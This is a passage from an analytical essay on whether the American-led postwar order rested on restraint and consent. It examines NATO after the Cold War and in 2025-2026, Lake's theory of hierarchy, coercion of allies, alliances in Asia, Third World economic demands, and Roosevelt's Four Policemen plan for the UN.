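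Waltz gives more importance to American power, describing NATO as a way of "maintaining and lengthening America's grip" on European foreign and military policy. In 1991 Reginald Bartholomew, an American under-secretary of state, warned the European members in a letter against forming independent positions on defence. France and Germany had hoped to develop a European defence policy through the Western European Union, a mostly dormant organization dating from 1954, but eventually placed it within NATO. Domestic politics also encouraged NATO's enlargement. Bill Clinton promoted it in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which had many voters of Eastern European descent, and American arms companies lobbied for it because new members would have to buy modern weapons.

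American power probably explains much of NATO's survival, but not all of the enthusiasm for it. Waltz himself describes Lech Wałęsa and Václav Havel, the Polish and Czech presidents, as clamouring to join. Weaker states were asking for American protection, as Ikenberry would expect, although their history with Moscow was reason enough. Russia objected, and still says that enlargement broke assurances it received in 1990, a claim Western governments dispute. Each new member extended American influence but also gave the United States another country to defend, so NATO's growth does not show whether the alliance restrained the United States.

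Schweller's list of American interventions since the Cold War fits the prediction that the United States would use force more freely once it had no rival. But allies took part in most of these operations and were the target of none, so the list is little evidence of how the United States treated the countries that were party to the bargain.

Allied influence was clearest in the Balkans. In 1993 Clinton proposed arming the Bosnian government and bombing the Serb forces attacking it. Britain and France, which had peacekeepers on the ground, objected, and he dropped the plan. The episode is only modest evidence of restraint, because Clinton was not eager to intervene. Waltz argues that the United States later acted only after Senator Robert Dole made Bosnia an issue in the coming presidential election, and that its aim was to preserve its leadership in Europe. He sees this as typical of a country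 that faces no serious threats, whose policy becomes "sporadic and self-willed".

During the 1999 war over Kosovo, allied governments reviewed proposed bombing targets and rejected some, to the annoyance of American commanders. Two years later, after the attacks of September 11, NATO's members invoked their promise of mutual defence for the first time. But the United States ran the war in Afghanistan through its own command and accepted allied help on its own terms, largely avoiding the constraint that NATO had placed on its generals in Kosovo.

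### The alliance in 2025 and 2026

On 14 February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a security conference in Munich that he worried less about Russia or China than about Europe's retreat from its own values. He criticized European governments for restricting speech and shunning anti-immigration parties. Trachtenberg notes that many Europeans took the speech badly. Friedrich Merz, who became German chancellor that May, spoke of an "epochal rupture" with the United States. Christoph Heusgen, who chaired the conference and had advised Angela Merkel for twelve years, said he feared that the two sides no longer shared as many values, and broke down in tears before he could finish his closing speech.

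The following month the United States briefly stopped sending military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, which Russia had invaded in 2022. In June NATO's members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, largely because of American pressure. In January 2026 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on eight European NATO members that opposed his demand for Greenland, a Danish territory. He dropped the threat within days, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. European governments had discussed retaliation and stock markets had fallen, so it is hard to say whether the alliance had much influence on his decision.

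The demand for Greenland is serious evidence against the self-binding account, because the United States was trying to take territory from an ally that had sent soldiers to Afghanistan alongside American troops. Trump had refused for a year to rule out using force. Denmark joined NATO in 1949, so it had about as long as any country to build up protection against American domination.

Congress provides better evidence of lock-in. A law passed in December 2023 bars a president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Another law, passed two years later, makes it harder to keep American troop levels in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days. NATO evidently has supporters in Washington who will legislate to protect it, as Ikenberry's theory implies. But no court has tested the first law, and neither law can make a president defend an ally under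 attack.

The strains of 2025 also do not fit a simple version of the threat explanation. Russia was fighting the largest war in Europe since 1945, so if danger from Moscow made the United States considerate, it should have treated its allies better than it had in the 1990s. A realist can reply that the United States no longer needs them as much. In 1950, Soviet control of Western Europe's industry might have changed the world balance of power. Russia is now much weaker than the Soviet Union was, and it threatens Europe far more than it threatens the United States. A danger that mainly frightens the allies gives the hegemon more power over them. This reply explains the events of 2025 well, but it also means that the threat explanation cannot predict much unless it specifies how much each side needs the other.

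### Why the test is imperfect

The years after 1991 are an imperfect test of whether the Soviet threat explains American restraint, because the threat was not the only thing that changed. American officials had spent their careers working with European allies, and habits that began because of the threat could have lasted for years without it. Both the Soviet threat explanation and the self-binding account are therefore consistent with a fairly considerate United States in the 1990s. Trouble with allies a generation later could mean that those habits had faded, that the institutions had weakened, or that Americans had elected a president who disliked both the habits and the institutions.

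New threats also appeared before the effect of losing the Soviet one could become clear. NATO was bombing Serb forces in Bosnia by 1994, terrorists attacked the United States in 2001, and Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. These events gave the alliance work for most of the period. China's growth gave the United States a new reason to want allies, though more in Asia than in Europe.

The Europeans may also have stayed with the United States because they had no alternative. Waltz argues that earlier great wars left enough strong states to form a new balance of power, while the end of the Cold War left only one. If so, the allies' loyalty is weak evidence that they trusted the United States. Waltz still expected a new balance to form, probably in the East, but said that theory could not predict when, so almost no evidence could count against his prediction.

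Cold War tensions rose and fell while NATO remained in place, which allows another comparison. Nixon closed the gold window and taxed his allies' exports in August 1971, when relations with Moscow were improving and the two sides were about to sign an agreement on Berlin, which fits the threat explanation. The Suez crisis fits less well. In November 1956, although Soviet tanks were crushing the Hungarian uprising, the United States refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw from Egypt. Eisenhower feared that the attack on Egypt would drive Arab governments towards Moscow, so the Soviet threat was one of his reasons for being hard on an ally.

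## Hierarchy, authority and coercion inside the American-led order

Britain gave in to the United States over Suez and remained one of its closest allies. An ally may give in because it thinks the stronger state has a right to decide the matter or because it fears the consequences of refusing, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Ikenberry's claim that weaker states consented to American leadership requires that they often gave in for the first reason. The political scientist David Lake has developed a theory of how one state could acquire a right to command another.

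### Authority in exchange for order

International relations scholars usually assume that no state has authority over any other, because no law confers it. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, argues that authority can also come from an exchange, in which subordinates grant a leader the right to command in return for order and protection. He calls this relational authority. Order here means that people are reasonably safe from violence, keep their property and can rely on promises. Subordinates accept the demands the leader must make to provide this order, and they accept that it may punish those who disobey.

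Authority between states is usually partial. A small country might accept that the United States can forbid it to ally with a rival, but not that the United States can order it to fight. Lake therefore treats hierarchy as a matter of degree. The more of another state's decisions the leader can rightfully control, the more hierarchical the relationship. Full sovereignty is at one end of the scale and empire at the other, with spheres of influence and protectorates in between.

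The arrangement lasts only while both sides keep to it. Lake expects leaders to defend their subordinates in a crisis more often than they defend other countries, though not every time, because a guaranteed rescue would tempt subordinates to take risks. He expects subordinates to spend less on defence, trade more and follow the leader into wars. Their contribution to these wars may be only symbolic, as it was for most of the Latin American states that followed the United States into the two world wars.

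The theory implies that a leader has to limit itself. Its authority covers only the demands that subordinates consider necessary for order. If it demands much more than that, or fails to protect them, they have little reason to obey except fear.

### Measuring hierarchy

Lake built four measures of American hierarchy for 1950 to 2000, scaling each so that its highest value in 1995 equals one. Two of them make up his index of security hierarchy, and the other two make up his index of economic hierarchy.

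| Measure | How Lake calculates it | Highest score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| American troops | Troops in the country divided by its population | Panama |
| Lack of independent allies | One divided by the number of its allies that are not also American allies, counting the country itself | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
| Currency | Four steps, from a floating currency to a currency board or use of the dollar | Eleven countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
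| Trade dependence | Trade with the United States as a share of GDP, minus similar shares for the other permanent members of the Security Council | Canada |

On the second measure, an American ally scores 1 if it has no independent allies and 0.25 if it has three. A country without a formal American alliance scores 0, which Lake admits is misleading for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel. The measure also puts most of Latin America level with most of Western Europe, although the United States treated the two regions very differently.

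Panama ranked highest on Lake's security index in 1995. In 1989, the United States had used its bases there to overthrow and capture the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega. Lake takes a country's acceptance of American troops as a sign that it regards their influence as legitimate, but Panama may have accepted them out of fear of what they could do to its government.

Canada ranked highest on Lake's economic index. Lake reasons that a government which fails for years to find other trading partners has tacitly accepted American influence. However, Canadian companies would probably sell mostly to the huge economy next door whatever their government thought of American leadership. Canada also refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, although one refusal doesn't contradict Lake's theory, which is about what subordinate states usually do.

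The measures are therefore better at detecting dependence than authority. They do capture some real changes, such as the growth of American economic hierarchy over Western Europe after the war, when governments there fixed their currencies to the dollar, and its disappearance by the early 1970s. Nixon ended the fixed-rate system, which gave European governments more control over their own monetary policy. Lake would expect a leader that stops providing a service to lose the authority that came with it, but in this case the United States wanted to give up both.

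### Do subordinates spend less on defence?

The main statistical result in Lake's *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) is that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defence relative to GDP than other states. Lake concludes that they appear to trade some of their sovereignty for protection.

The small states might also be getting the protection without giving up much sovereignty. According to the Cato Institute (2023), an American think tank, the United States has averaged about 36% of allied GDP since about 1960 but more than 61% of allied defence spending. By those figures, it has spent nearly three times as large a share of its income on defence as its allies have. Olson's theory of public goods predicts this kind of imbalance even if the small states never obey an order.

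Lake also reports that his measures usually lose statistical significance once he controls for region. He attributes this to hierarchies clustering by region, which makes the two effects hard to separate. That is reasonable, but a sceptic could say that Latin American governments spend little on defence because they have few dangerous neighbours. Lake would credit the United States with keeping their neighbours peaceful, and his data cannot settle the disagreement.

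NATO is a more serious exception. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2017), in *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, studied American deployments from 1950 to 2005 and found that a host's response depends partly on whether its neighbours also host American troops. They cite their earlier finding that many countries spend less on defence as the number of American troops on their territory grows, while NATO members spend more. In a 2015 conference paper, they also found that NATO allies spend more when the United States has more troops elsewhere in their region.

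Lake's history of the alliance suggests one reason. At American insistence, the North Atlantic Treaty committed members to "self-help and mutual aid", and NATO's annual reviews made governments explain publicly why they had missed their defence targets. Or the United States and its allies may both have done more when the Soviet threat looked worse. Either way, Lake's exchange of autonomy for lower military spending does not describe NATO very well, and NATO is at the centre of Ikenberry's bargain.

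### Restraint without binding institutions

Lake and Ikenberry disagree about whose freedom NATO reduced. In Lake's account, the alliance extended American authority over Europe. Its supreme commander was always an American general who reported to the president, and a 1949 law required recipients of military aid to grant the United States bases and operating rights. Lake also finds that a hierarchy can be peaceful without strong institutions. He describes the Organization of American States as largely an instrument of the United States, yet North America has one of the world's most peaceful regional orders.

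Lake's theory nevertheless supports part of the self-binding account, because it avoids Schweller's dilemma. The leading state holds back because it would otherwise lose authority, which adds to *L*, the loss from breaking a rule. American restraint could then have been deliberate and involved sacrifice, as Ikenberry says, even if no institution enforced it. But critics can also use the theory to explain that restraint without treating institutions as necessary.

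Lake's version of consent can also be very thin. He argues that other subordinate states can make a leader's rule over a country legitimate even if that country rejects it. In 1964, for example, the OAS voted for mandatory sanctions on all trade with Cuba except food and medicine. After American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, the OAS turned the operation into a multilateral mission under Brazilian command within weeks, though the Latin American contingent never reached 14% of the size of the American one. Approval from the neighbours may have helped the United States diplomatically, but it hardly shows that Cubans or Dominicans consented.

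### Joining because staying out is worse

Lloyd Gruber, another political scientist, argues that a strong state can remove the status quo as an option, so that weaker states join a new arrangement they like less than the old one. Suppose existing arrangements are worth 10 to a small country. A powerful state and its partners then create a new arrangement that is worth 7 to the small country if it joins. Staying out is worth only 4, because most of its old partners have left. The small country will join without being threatened, although it would rather have kept the old arrangements. Its decision to join is therefore not evidence that the new arrangement made it better off than before.

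Lake describes how a leader that protects one country can threaten to take its side in disputes with its neighbours, who may then submit to the leader to keep it even-handed. He believes the United States used this leverage in Europe by threatening to rearm West Germany unilaterally. Trachtenberg's account of the allied refusals in 1950 suggests that American power was more limited, but the two accounts are partly compatible because France delayed German rearmament without preventing it.

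Gruber's argument does not fit the founding of NATO very well, because the United States had not created the danger of staying out. Western European governments feared the Soviet Union and wanted American help. Their bad alternatives weakened their bargaining position, but accepting help against another state's threat is closer to real consent than joining an arrangement because its leader has wrecked the previous one.

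### Coercion of allies and covert intervention

Patrick Porter believes that admirers of the liberal order leave out most of the force that went into it. In a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, he argues that the United States upheld the order by departing from its principles, and that presidents had coerced allies long before Donald Trump.

Suez is one of Porter's main examples. The United States applied financial pressure, which he sums up as "no ceasefire: no loans", and its warships in the Mediterranean followed British ships, interfered with their radar and sonar, and lit them up with searchlights at night. The United States wanted to stop an attack that it regarded as a breach of the rules, and under Lake's theory a leader may punish a subordinate for breaking them. British ministers probably did not recognise any such right, since they had hidden their plans from Washington.

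In another quarrel with Britain, in 1973 and 1974, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger suspended intelligence and nuclear cooperation to punish Britain for not cooperating on an American declaration of principles and the confidentiality of diplomatic talks. Neither issue had much to do with keeping order, so the suspension looks less like the enforcement of rules, and on Lake's theory it was pressure without authority.

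Porter also names twelve countries whose governments the United States overthrew or tried to overthrow after 1945, including Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Some of those governments had won elections. His list shows that the United States repeatedly denied other countries the self-determination it claimed to support. It is less useful for measuring how often this happened, because Porter does not define an attempt, count the attempts in each country or compare them with the cases in which the United States tolerated a government it disliked. Greece was the only one of the twelve in NATO during the Cold War, so the list mostly concerns countries outside Ikenberry's bargain among the industrial democracies.

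Before Italy's 1948 election, the Central Intelligence Agency funded anti-communist parties and forged documents to discredit the Communist Party. Italians also heard that the United States would refuse entry to anyone who publicly supported the party. The communists lost, and in 1949 Italy became a founding member of NATO. The winners might have won without this help, but the United States had interfered with the process through which Italians were supposed to consent to the American-led order.

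Dictatorships are a problem for any theory based on consent. Portugal belonged to NATO under authoritarian rule, as Greece did for some years, and South Korea was an American ally under the dictators Syngman Rhee and Park Chung Hee. Lake says that the citizens of a subordinate state grant authority to the leading state. When a dictator signs an alliance, this shows that he wants American protection, perhaps partly against his own citizens, but it shows very little about what those citizens would accept.

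Some of Porter's critics think he tries to prove too much. A Lowy Institute review of his later book observes that he uses the same history to show that the liberal order was a myth and that it had extraordinary power. Wohlforth, in the discussion by Craig and colleagues, argues that scholars such as Ikenberry and Keohane always knew that the United States bullied allies and supported dictators, but were trying to explain the cooperation that also happened. This is a fair defence of their research, but it does not show how much of the cooperation depended on the bullying.

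### De Gaulle and West Germany

Charles de Gaulle, France's president from 1959 to 1969, did not think Europe's consent was real. In February 1963, according to Alain Peyrefitte's record of their conversations, he called NATO a *faux-semblant*, or sham, "a device for disguising the fact that America had a stranglehold on Europe". Trachtenberg, who quotes the remark, replies that Western Europe's dependence on American military power was obvious to everyone, and that NATO did little to hide it.

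De Gaulle's own behaviour counts against his claim of a stranglehold. He took France out of NATO's military command in 1966 and kept the alliance's protection. His foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, later explained that France could do this because the United States defended Europe for its own reasons, so European security did not depend on Europeans' "degree of docility".

Trachtenberg accepts that most Europeans did not go this far, but he doubts that they saw American leadership as legitimate. He attributes their deference to fear, as in West Germany's acceptance of non-nuclear status in 1963. Porter likewise writes that the United States used the threat of abandonment to end nuclear programmes in West Germany, Japan and Taiwan.

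West Germany depended on American troops more than any other large ally did, so the threat was frightening. But the outcome also resembles Lake's exchange, since West Germany gave up a major part of its military independence and the troops stayed. Its neighbours, which Germany had invaded a generation earlier, also had reasons to welcome the result. Fear and consent may both have contributed, and their relative weight depends on what West German leaders thought they owed the United States. A single case with unusually high stakes is also weak evidence for a claim about Europeans in general, especially given the allied refusals of the 1950s.

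### What would count as consent?

Ikenberry replies that hierarchy and consent existed together. As Trachtenberg quotes him, he wrote that the United States would have "privileges and discretionary authority", which other countries would tolerate as long as American power stayed within limits. Occasional coercion is therefore compatible with his account. To test that account, we would need to know the limits before the United States reached them, because otherwise any pressure that allies tolerated would count as within them.

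He can also say that the order was gentler than the alternatives, and most of his critics agree. Wohlforth calls it "the most liberal international order that has ever existed". Porter says it was clearly more liberal than its predecessors, and he concedes that other states helped to create it and that it was partly an "empire by invitation". In a critical review of Porter for the Hudson Institute, the defence is that America's allies generally share its values, or at least prefer its influence to that of the Chinese Communist Party. These are good reasons to prefer American leadership to Soviet or Chinese leadership, but allies can have that preference without thinking that the United States has a right to rule them.

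Better evidence would come from what happens when a country withdraws its consent. The United States removed its forces from France when de Gaulle asked, and Lake writes that Saudi Arabia later forced the United States to give up its bases there. Mexico left the main inter-American defence treaty in 2004. But Cuba faced decades of sanctions after it rejected American leadership. Hungary and Czechoslovakia fared much worse when they tried to loosen Soviet control. By this test, consent was fairly strong in Western Europe and much weaker in the Caribbean during the Cold War.

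Private records would also help. They would support Lake's theory if officials felt obliged to agree to American requests even when they expected no punishment for refusing, and Trachtenberg's view if officials mainly worried about losing American troops or loans. Historians would need such records from many allies, including those that rarely quarrelled with the United States, because threats are far more common in famous crises than in ordinary diplomacy.

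Lake's measures could also show whether the United States has lost authority since 2025. If its demands exceed what allies accept, the allies would be expected to rely on it less. Higher defence spending is ambiguous, because European governments may be obeying an American request or preparing to manage without American help. New alliances that exclude the United States, and forces that can operate without American commanders, satellites and ammunition, would be much clearer signs that allies no longer accept American leadership.

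## How much of the world the postwar order covered

Most of the evidence for American restraint comes from Western Europe, Canada and Japan. Critics accept some of it but argue that the United States showed restraint within this group and hardly any outside it, as its covert interventions in the Third World suggest. This criticism barely weakens Ikenberry's narrower theory, but it matters to anyone who expects the United States to treat a rival as it treated West Germany.

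### Bounded and international orders

Mearsheimer (2018), in *The Rise & Fall of the Liberal International Order*, calls an order international only if it includes all the great powers. A bounded order is a set of institutions that leaves out at least one great power. By these definitions, the Cold War had three orders. The United States led a bounded Western order that included NATO, the IMF, the World Bank and the GATT. The Soviet Union led a bounded communist order that included the Warsaw Pact and the trade organization Comecon. The two superpowers also shared a thin international order, made up of the UN and agreements that suited them both, such as the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

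Mearsheimer denies that even the Western order was liberal at its core. In his view, it existed mainly to make the West strong enough to contain and defeat the Soviet Union, and the United States promoted democracy only when doing so did not interfere with that aim. After the Soviet collapse, American leaders tried to make the Western order both liberal and international, mainly by bringing Russia and China into its institutions. He expects the result to be a limited international order for managing the world economy, alongside rival security orders led by the United States and China.

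His claim about membership is more convincing than his claim about liberalism. He holds that any order led by a great power with a rival will be realist, even if all the great powers are liberal democracies. The label therefore depends on the number of great powers and is little evidence of how the United States treated its allies. Ikenberry could accept the label and still be right about the bargain.

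Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, objects that the idea of a liberal order is inward-looking, because it explains how members treat one another but not how they treat outsiders. The Soviet Union was not a democracy, did not belong to NATO, had not granted the United States any authority and traded little with the West, so none of the usual explanations for cooperation inside the order applied to it. Glaser attributes the Cold War peace to other causes, including nuclear weapons and NATO's ability to deter an attack. China later joined the world economy, but its relations with the United States worsened as trade increased.

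Glaser acknowledges that Ikenberry knew the order covered only part of a divided world, and a theory about allies can still be right if it doesn't explain relations with enemies. But Glaser also doubts that institutions could reassure the order's own members when the stakes were high. Ikenberry's example of such reassurance is joint control over German industry. Glaser responds that even before the Cold War began, British and French leaders thought a purely European institution would be too weak to restrain a rearmed Germany, and wanted American power in Europe as well.

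Amitav Acharya, a scholar of Asia, argued in *The End of American World Order* (2014) that the American-led order was never truly global, because the Soviet bloc, China, India and much of the developing world were wholly or partly outside it. Paul Staniland, who studies South Asian politics, argued in a 2018 essay for the website Lawfare that people nostalgic for the liberal order exaggerate what it achieved. For much of Asia, the Cold War was a time of wars and American-backed dictators. He also thinks the idea of a liberal order offers little guidance on many current questions.

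### Members and votes

The economic institutions were less exclusively Western than Mearsheimer's scheme suggests. Nearly half of the GATT's 23 founding members in 1947 were developing countries, including India, Pakistan, Brazil, Chile and Cuba. Japan, which is part of the bargain Ikenberry describes, did not join until 1955. Even then, 14 members, including Britain and France, at first refused to apply the agreement to it.

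Membership benefited poor countries less, however. Rich members mostly cut tariffs on the manufactured goods they sold to one another. In 1955 the United States obtained a waiver for its limits on farm imports, and from 1961 the rich importers negotiated special restrictions on cotton textiles, which they extended to other fabrics in 1974. Many poor countries could export farm goods and textiles more easily than anything else. Poor countries made few tariff cuts of their own.

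In the IMF, votes depend mainly on quotas, the sums that members pay in. The United States began with about a third of the votes. Amendments to the Fund's rules originally needed 80% of the total, but in 1978, when the American share was close to 20%, members raised the threshold to 85%, which preserved the American veto.

| Member | Share of IMF votes | Share of world output, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
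| United States | 16.5% | 26% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 4% |
| China | 6.1% | 17% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4% |
| Britain and France | 4.0% each | 3% each |
| India | 2.6% | 4% |

China has about as many votes in the IMF as Japan, although its economy is more than four times as large. The United States also has a smaller share of votes than of world output, but it is the only country that can block an amendment alone. In 2010 governments agreed to move about 6% of quotas to emerging and developing economies, but Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. The United States has a similar share of votes and a similar veto in the World Bank, whose presidents have all been American citizens.

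### Why Asia had no NATO

The United States treated its Asian allies differently from its European ones. In 1954 it founded the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) with seven other countries, of which only Thailand and the Philippines were in Southeast Asia. NATO's members regard an attack on one as an attack on all, while SEATO's members promised only to regard such an attack as a threat to peace and safety. SEATO had no unified command or assigned forces. The United States made separate alliances with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, an arrangement known as "hub and spokes" because the allies had few ties with one another.

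Hemmer and Katzenstein, in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), quote a Defense Department official who warned that copying NATO in Asia could "reduce, without compensating military advantage, United States military freedom of action". The remark supports Ikenberry's account of Europe, because it suggests American officials expected a multilateral alliance to limit them. But it also shows they were unwilling to accept the same limit everywhere.

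Hemmer and Katzenstein attribute the difference mainly to identity. American officials saw Europeans as rough equals in a shared civilization, and Asians as foreign and in some ways inferior. Will Clayton, a former assistant secretary of state, told the Senate that he hoped NATO would lead to a union of free countries "composed of the white race". Even politicians who thought Asia mattered more than Europe did not want a multilateral alliance in Asia.

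Several other explanations for why Asia had no equivalent of NATO fit only one region. The United States was far stronger than its Asian allies, but in the late 1940s it was also far stronger than the Europeans. Asian governments feared Japan, but Germany's neighbours had at least as much reason to fear Germany. The Korean War was fought in Asia, but it led to a military build-up in NATO and not to a similar alliance in Asia.

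Cha (2010), in *Powerplay*, gives more weight to control. He defines a powerplay as an alliance between unequal states that gives the stronger one as much control as possible over the weaker one. South Korea's Syngman Rhee wanted to march north, and Chiang Kai-shek, who had retreated to Taiwan, wanted to reconquer mainland China. American officials feared that either man might drag the United States into a war. But they also believed that if one country fell to communism, others could follow, so they could not simply abandon these allies.

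A separate alliance made each government dependent on American aid, which Washington could withhold without putting the matter to a committee. In a 2016 public talk titled *Powerplay*, Cha and Myers give the example of Dwight Eisenhower delaying a shipment of aircraft until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma. Rhee, Chiang and President Elpidio Quirino of the Philippines all proposed some kind of Asian NATO, but the United States showed little enthusiasm. In his book of the same title, Cha calls the result "an informal empire of sorts in Asia".

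Cha's explanation works best for Taiwan and South Korea, where he has records of officials discussing the danger and using aid to contain it. It works less well for Japan, which had no civil war to resume. He argues that the United States wanted control over Japan because it was the region's only potential great power. But he also reports that Australia, New Zealand and Japan itself preferred separate ties with Washington, so the bilateral system was not purely an American choice.

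Identity explains the wider pattern, including American doubts about Asian governments that were unlikely to start a war. But Hemmer and Katzenstein call their evidence about the sources of identity sketchy, and identity was clearly not the only factor. Britain and France belonged to SEATO, yet the United States did not want to work with them in Asia as it did in Europe, partly because it disliked being associated with their colonies. NATO admitted Portugal, a dictatorship, because it needed the Azores.

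Latin America is a problem for both explanations. In the Rio Treaty of 1947, the United States and the Latin American republics agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, two years before NATO's members did. American officials hardly saw Latin Americans as equals, and they wanted a great deal of control over the region. The treaty did not stop the United States from overthrowing Guatemala's government in 1954, so a multilateral alliance alone is poor evidence of restraint.

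In his own *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, Acharya criticizes these explanations for concentrating on the United States. He attributes the absence of an Asian NATO to a norm against collective defence that Asian leaders developed in their early postwar meetings. At the 1955 Bandung conference in Indonesia, for example, 29 Asian and African governments opposed the use of collective defence to serve the particular interests of the great powers. The norm helps explain why India and Indonesia stayed out of SEATO, but not why the United States turned down the leaders who wanted a stronger alliance.

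*'We need allies and collective security'* offers a newer theory that also starts from what the allies were prepared to do. In this theory, weaker states can commit themselves to collective security to convince their protector that they will help defend the status quo. If this explains NATO, its multilateral form was meant to bind the Europeans as well as the United States.

### The demands of 1974

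On 1 May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order. Its demands came from the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that by then had more than 77 members. These countries wanted the right to nationalize foreign companies, higher and steadier prices for their raw materials, easier access to rich countries' markets, more aid, and more say in the IMF and the World Bank. After oil exporters succeeded in raising prices, other producers hoped to gain similar power.

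The coalition easily won its votes in the General Assembly. In December 1974 the Assembly approved a charter of states' economic rights and duties by 120 votes to 6, with the United States, Britain and West Germany among the six. But Assembly resolutions do not bind governments on such matters, and the institutions that made the important decisions conceded much less to the coalition.

- **Commodity prices.** Developing countries proposed a fund of $6 billion to stabilize prices. In 1980 governments agreed on one of $750 million, which did not begin work until 1989.
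- **Trade.** In 1979 the GATT's members permanently allowed rich countries to charge developing countries lower tariffs, but did not oblige them to. The American scheme left out most textiles and shoes.
- **Votes.** A 1976 agreement roughly doubled the oil exporters' share of IMF quotas and left that of other developing countries about the same.

At a summit in Cancún in 1981, Ronald Reagan resisted moving the main economic negotiations to the UN, where poor countries had a majority. The following year Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts, and many of the governments that had demanded new rules soon asked the IMF for loans.

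Outsiders did best where they had money or could act alone. Oil-producing countries took over most of the foreign companies' holdings during the 1970s, and the United States did not use force to reverse this. The United States refused allies as well as outsiders. It had stopped exchanging its allies' dollars for gold only three years before the outsiders made their demands, and those demands would have transferred so much wealth that they might have been refused whoever made them. Tariff preferences allow a closer comparison. The United States accepted a European common market that permanently discriminated against American exports, while it gave poor countries preferences that it could withdraw at any time.

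### Latin America at Bretton Woods

Eric Helleiner, a political scientist, disputes the idea that rich countries designed the economic order without considering poor ones. In *Forgotten Foundations of Bretton Woods* (2014), he shows that American planners took development seriously from the start. Harry Dexter White, the Treasury official who led the American planning, helped draft a proposal for an Inter-American Bank in 1940 and carried some of its ideas into his plans for the IMF and the World Bank.

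Nineteen of the 44 governments at the 1944 conference were Latin American. Mexico's delegates secured a clause requiring the World Bank to give "equitable consideration" to development as well as reconstruction. Latin American countries also won two guaranteed seats on the Fund's original board of twelve. India had less success when it tried to add the development of poorer countries to the Fund's purposes.

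This is good evidence that some countries outside the industrial West had a voice when governments wrote the rules, but weaker evidence that they kept it. The World Bank's first loan, in 1947, was $250 million to France, and its first to a developing country, a year later, was $16 million to Chile. Helleiner himself finds that American interest in development faded after the war. That interest had come partly from fear of German influence in Latin America, so the region may have mattered less to Washington once Germany was beaten.

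### What happened when outsiders joined

Membership in these institutions grew quickly after 1990. The GATT had 128 members at the end of 1994, and the WTO had 166 by 2024. Russia joined the IMF and the World Bank in 1992 and the WTO in 2012. China had taken Taiwan's place in the IMF and the World Bank in 1980, and it joined the WTO in December 2001. So many governments are unlikely to have spent years applying if the institutions had served only the West.

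They may still have joined because the alternatives were worse, as Gruber's argument implies. Comecon dissolved in 1991, and a country outside the WTO had little protection against its members' tariffs. China also accepted terms that the founding members never faced. For 12 years, other members could use a special procedure to restrict sudden increases in Chinese exports, and for 15 years they could calculate anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods by methods less favourable to China.

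Membership did give newcomers some protection. In Brewster and Chilton's small sample, allies and democracies that won trade cases against the United States did not fare significantly better than other winners. In trade, a country's legal rights may therefore matter more than whether it belongs to the West.

In security matters, no comparable institution protects a rival. The most likely reasons for American restraint towards allies are that the United States needed their help, saw them as part of the same community and gave them ways to influence its decisions. A rival lacks most of these advantages, so decades of good treatment for West Germany are weak evidence of how the United States would treat China. Hemmer and Katzenstein cite psychological experiments in which people dividing rewards within their own group tried to increase the total, but cared more about staying ahead when outsiders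 were involved, even if the groups were arbitrary. Governments may behave differently from people in experiments, but the finding is a reason to expect them to be less generous to a rival than to an ally.

Cold War arms control is better evidence about rivals. The United States observed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for almost thirty years, and for most of that time Moscow could have answered new American defences by building more missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker. George W. Bush's administration said it was worried about missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea, so Russia's weakness was not the only possible reason. But the treaty required only six months' notice and gave Russia no way to stop the United States from leaving.

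## Empire and race in the founding of the United Nations

The criticism that the postwar order was a Western club applies less to the United Nations than to NATO, because the UN aimed at worldwide membership. Revisionist historians argue instead that the UN's founders designed it to keep the great powers in charge and to protect colonial empires, and that many of the founders took white rule for granted. If these historians are right about the design, the UN Charter is a poor example of a strong state accepting limits on its power.

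### The Four Policemen

In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt did not want a world organization. Wertheim (2019), in *Instrumental Internationalism*, writes that he removed the words "effective international organization" from a draft of the Atlantic Charter and told Winston Churchill that only their two countries could keep the peace after the war. By May 1942 he had added the Soviet Union and possibly China to this group. He told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that these "policemen" should keep enough forces to impose peace and that every other country, even France, should disarm. According to the American record that Trachtenberg quotes, a country that menaced the peace would be "blockaded and then if still recalcitrant, bombed".

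Roosevelt explained a fuller version of his plan to Joseph Stalin at Tehran in November 1943. The State Department's *Bohlen Minutes* record a plan for three bodies. About 35 countries would meet to discuss problems and make recommendations. A committee of ten would deal with food, health and economic questions. The Four Policemen would handle threats to peace. They would close the borders of a small country in turmoil or, in serious cases, send an ultimatum and then bomb and perhaps invade. Stalin doubted that small European nations would like this.

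Stalin asked whether the committee's decisions would bind the nations of the world. Roosevelt answered "yes and no", and said he did not believe Congress would accept such a decision as binding. Roosevelt was planning to bomb other countries into compliance while assuming that the United States could not be compelled to comply.

According to Wertheim, the plan grew into an organization for all countries because American planners feared that voters would reject an open partnership of great powers as imperialism. In March 1942 Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, told a planning committee that they needed "a sop for the smaller states". The committee proposed giving a few small countries rotating seats on a council, without the veto that every member of the League of Nations council had held. The planners also dropped the League's obligation to punish aggressors, which left the great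 powers free to decide what counted as a threat. Welles won Roosevelt over in January 1943. Two months later the president told the British that small countries could use an assembly to "blow off steam".

Wertheim explicitly disagrees with Ikenberry, concluding that the planners wanted the UN to project American power without constraining it at all. His evidence is strong because it comes from private minutes, in which officials had little reason to pretend. But it shows what the planners wanted in 1942 and 1943, when they still had to negotiate with other governments.

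### How the great powers settled the veto

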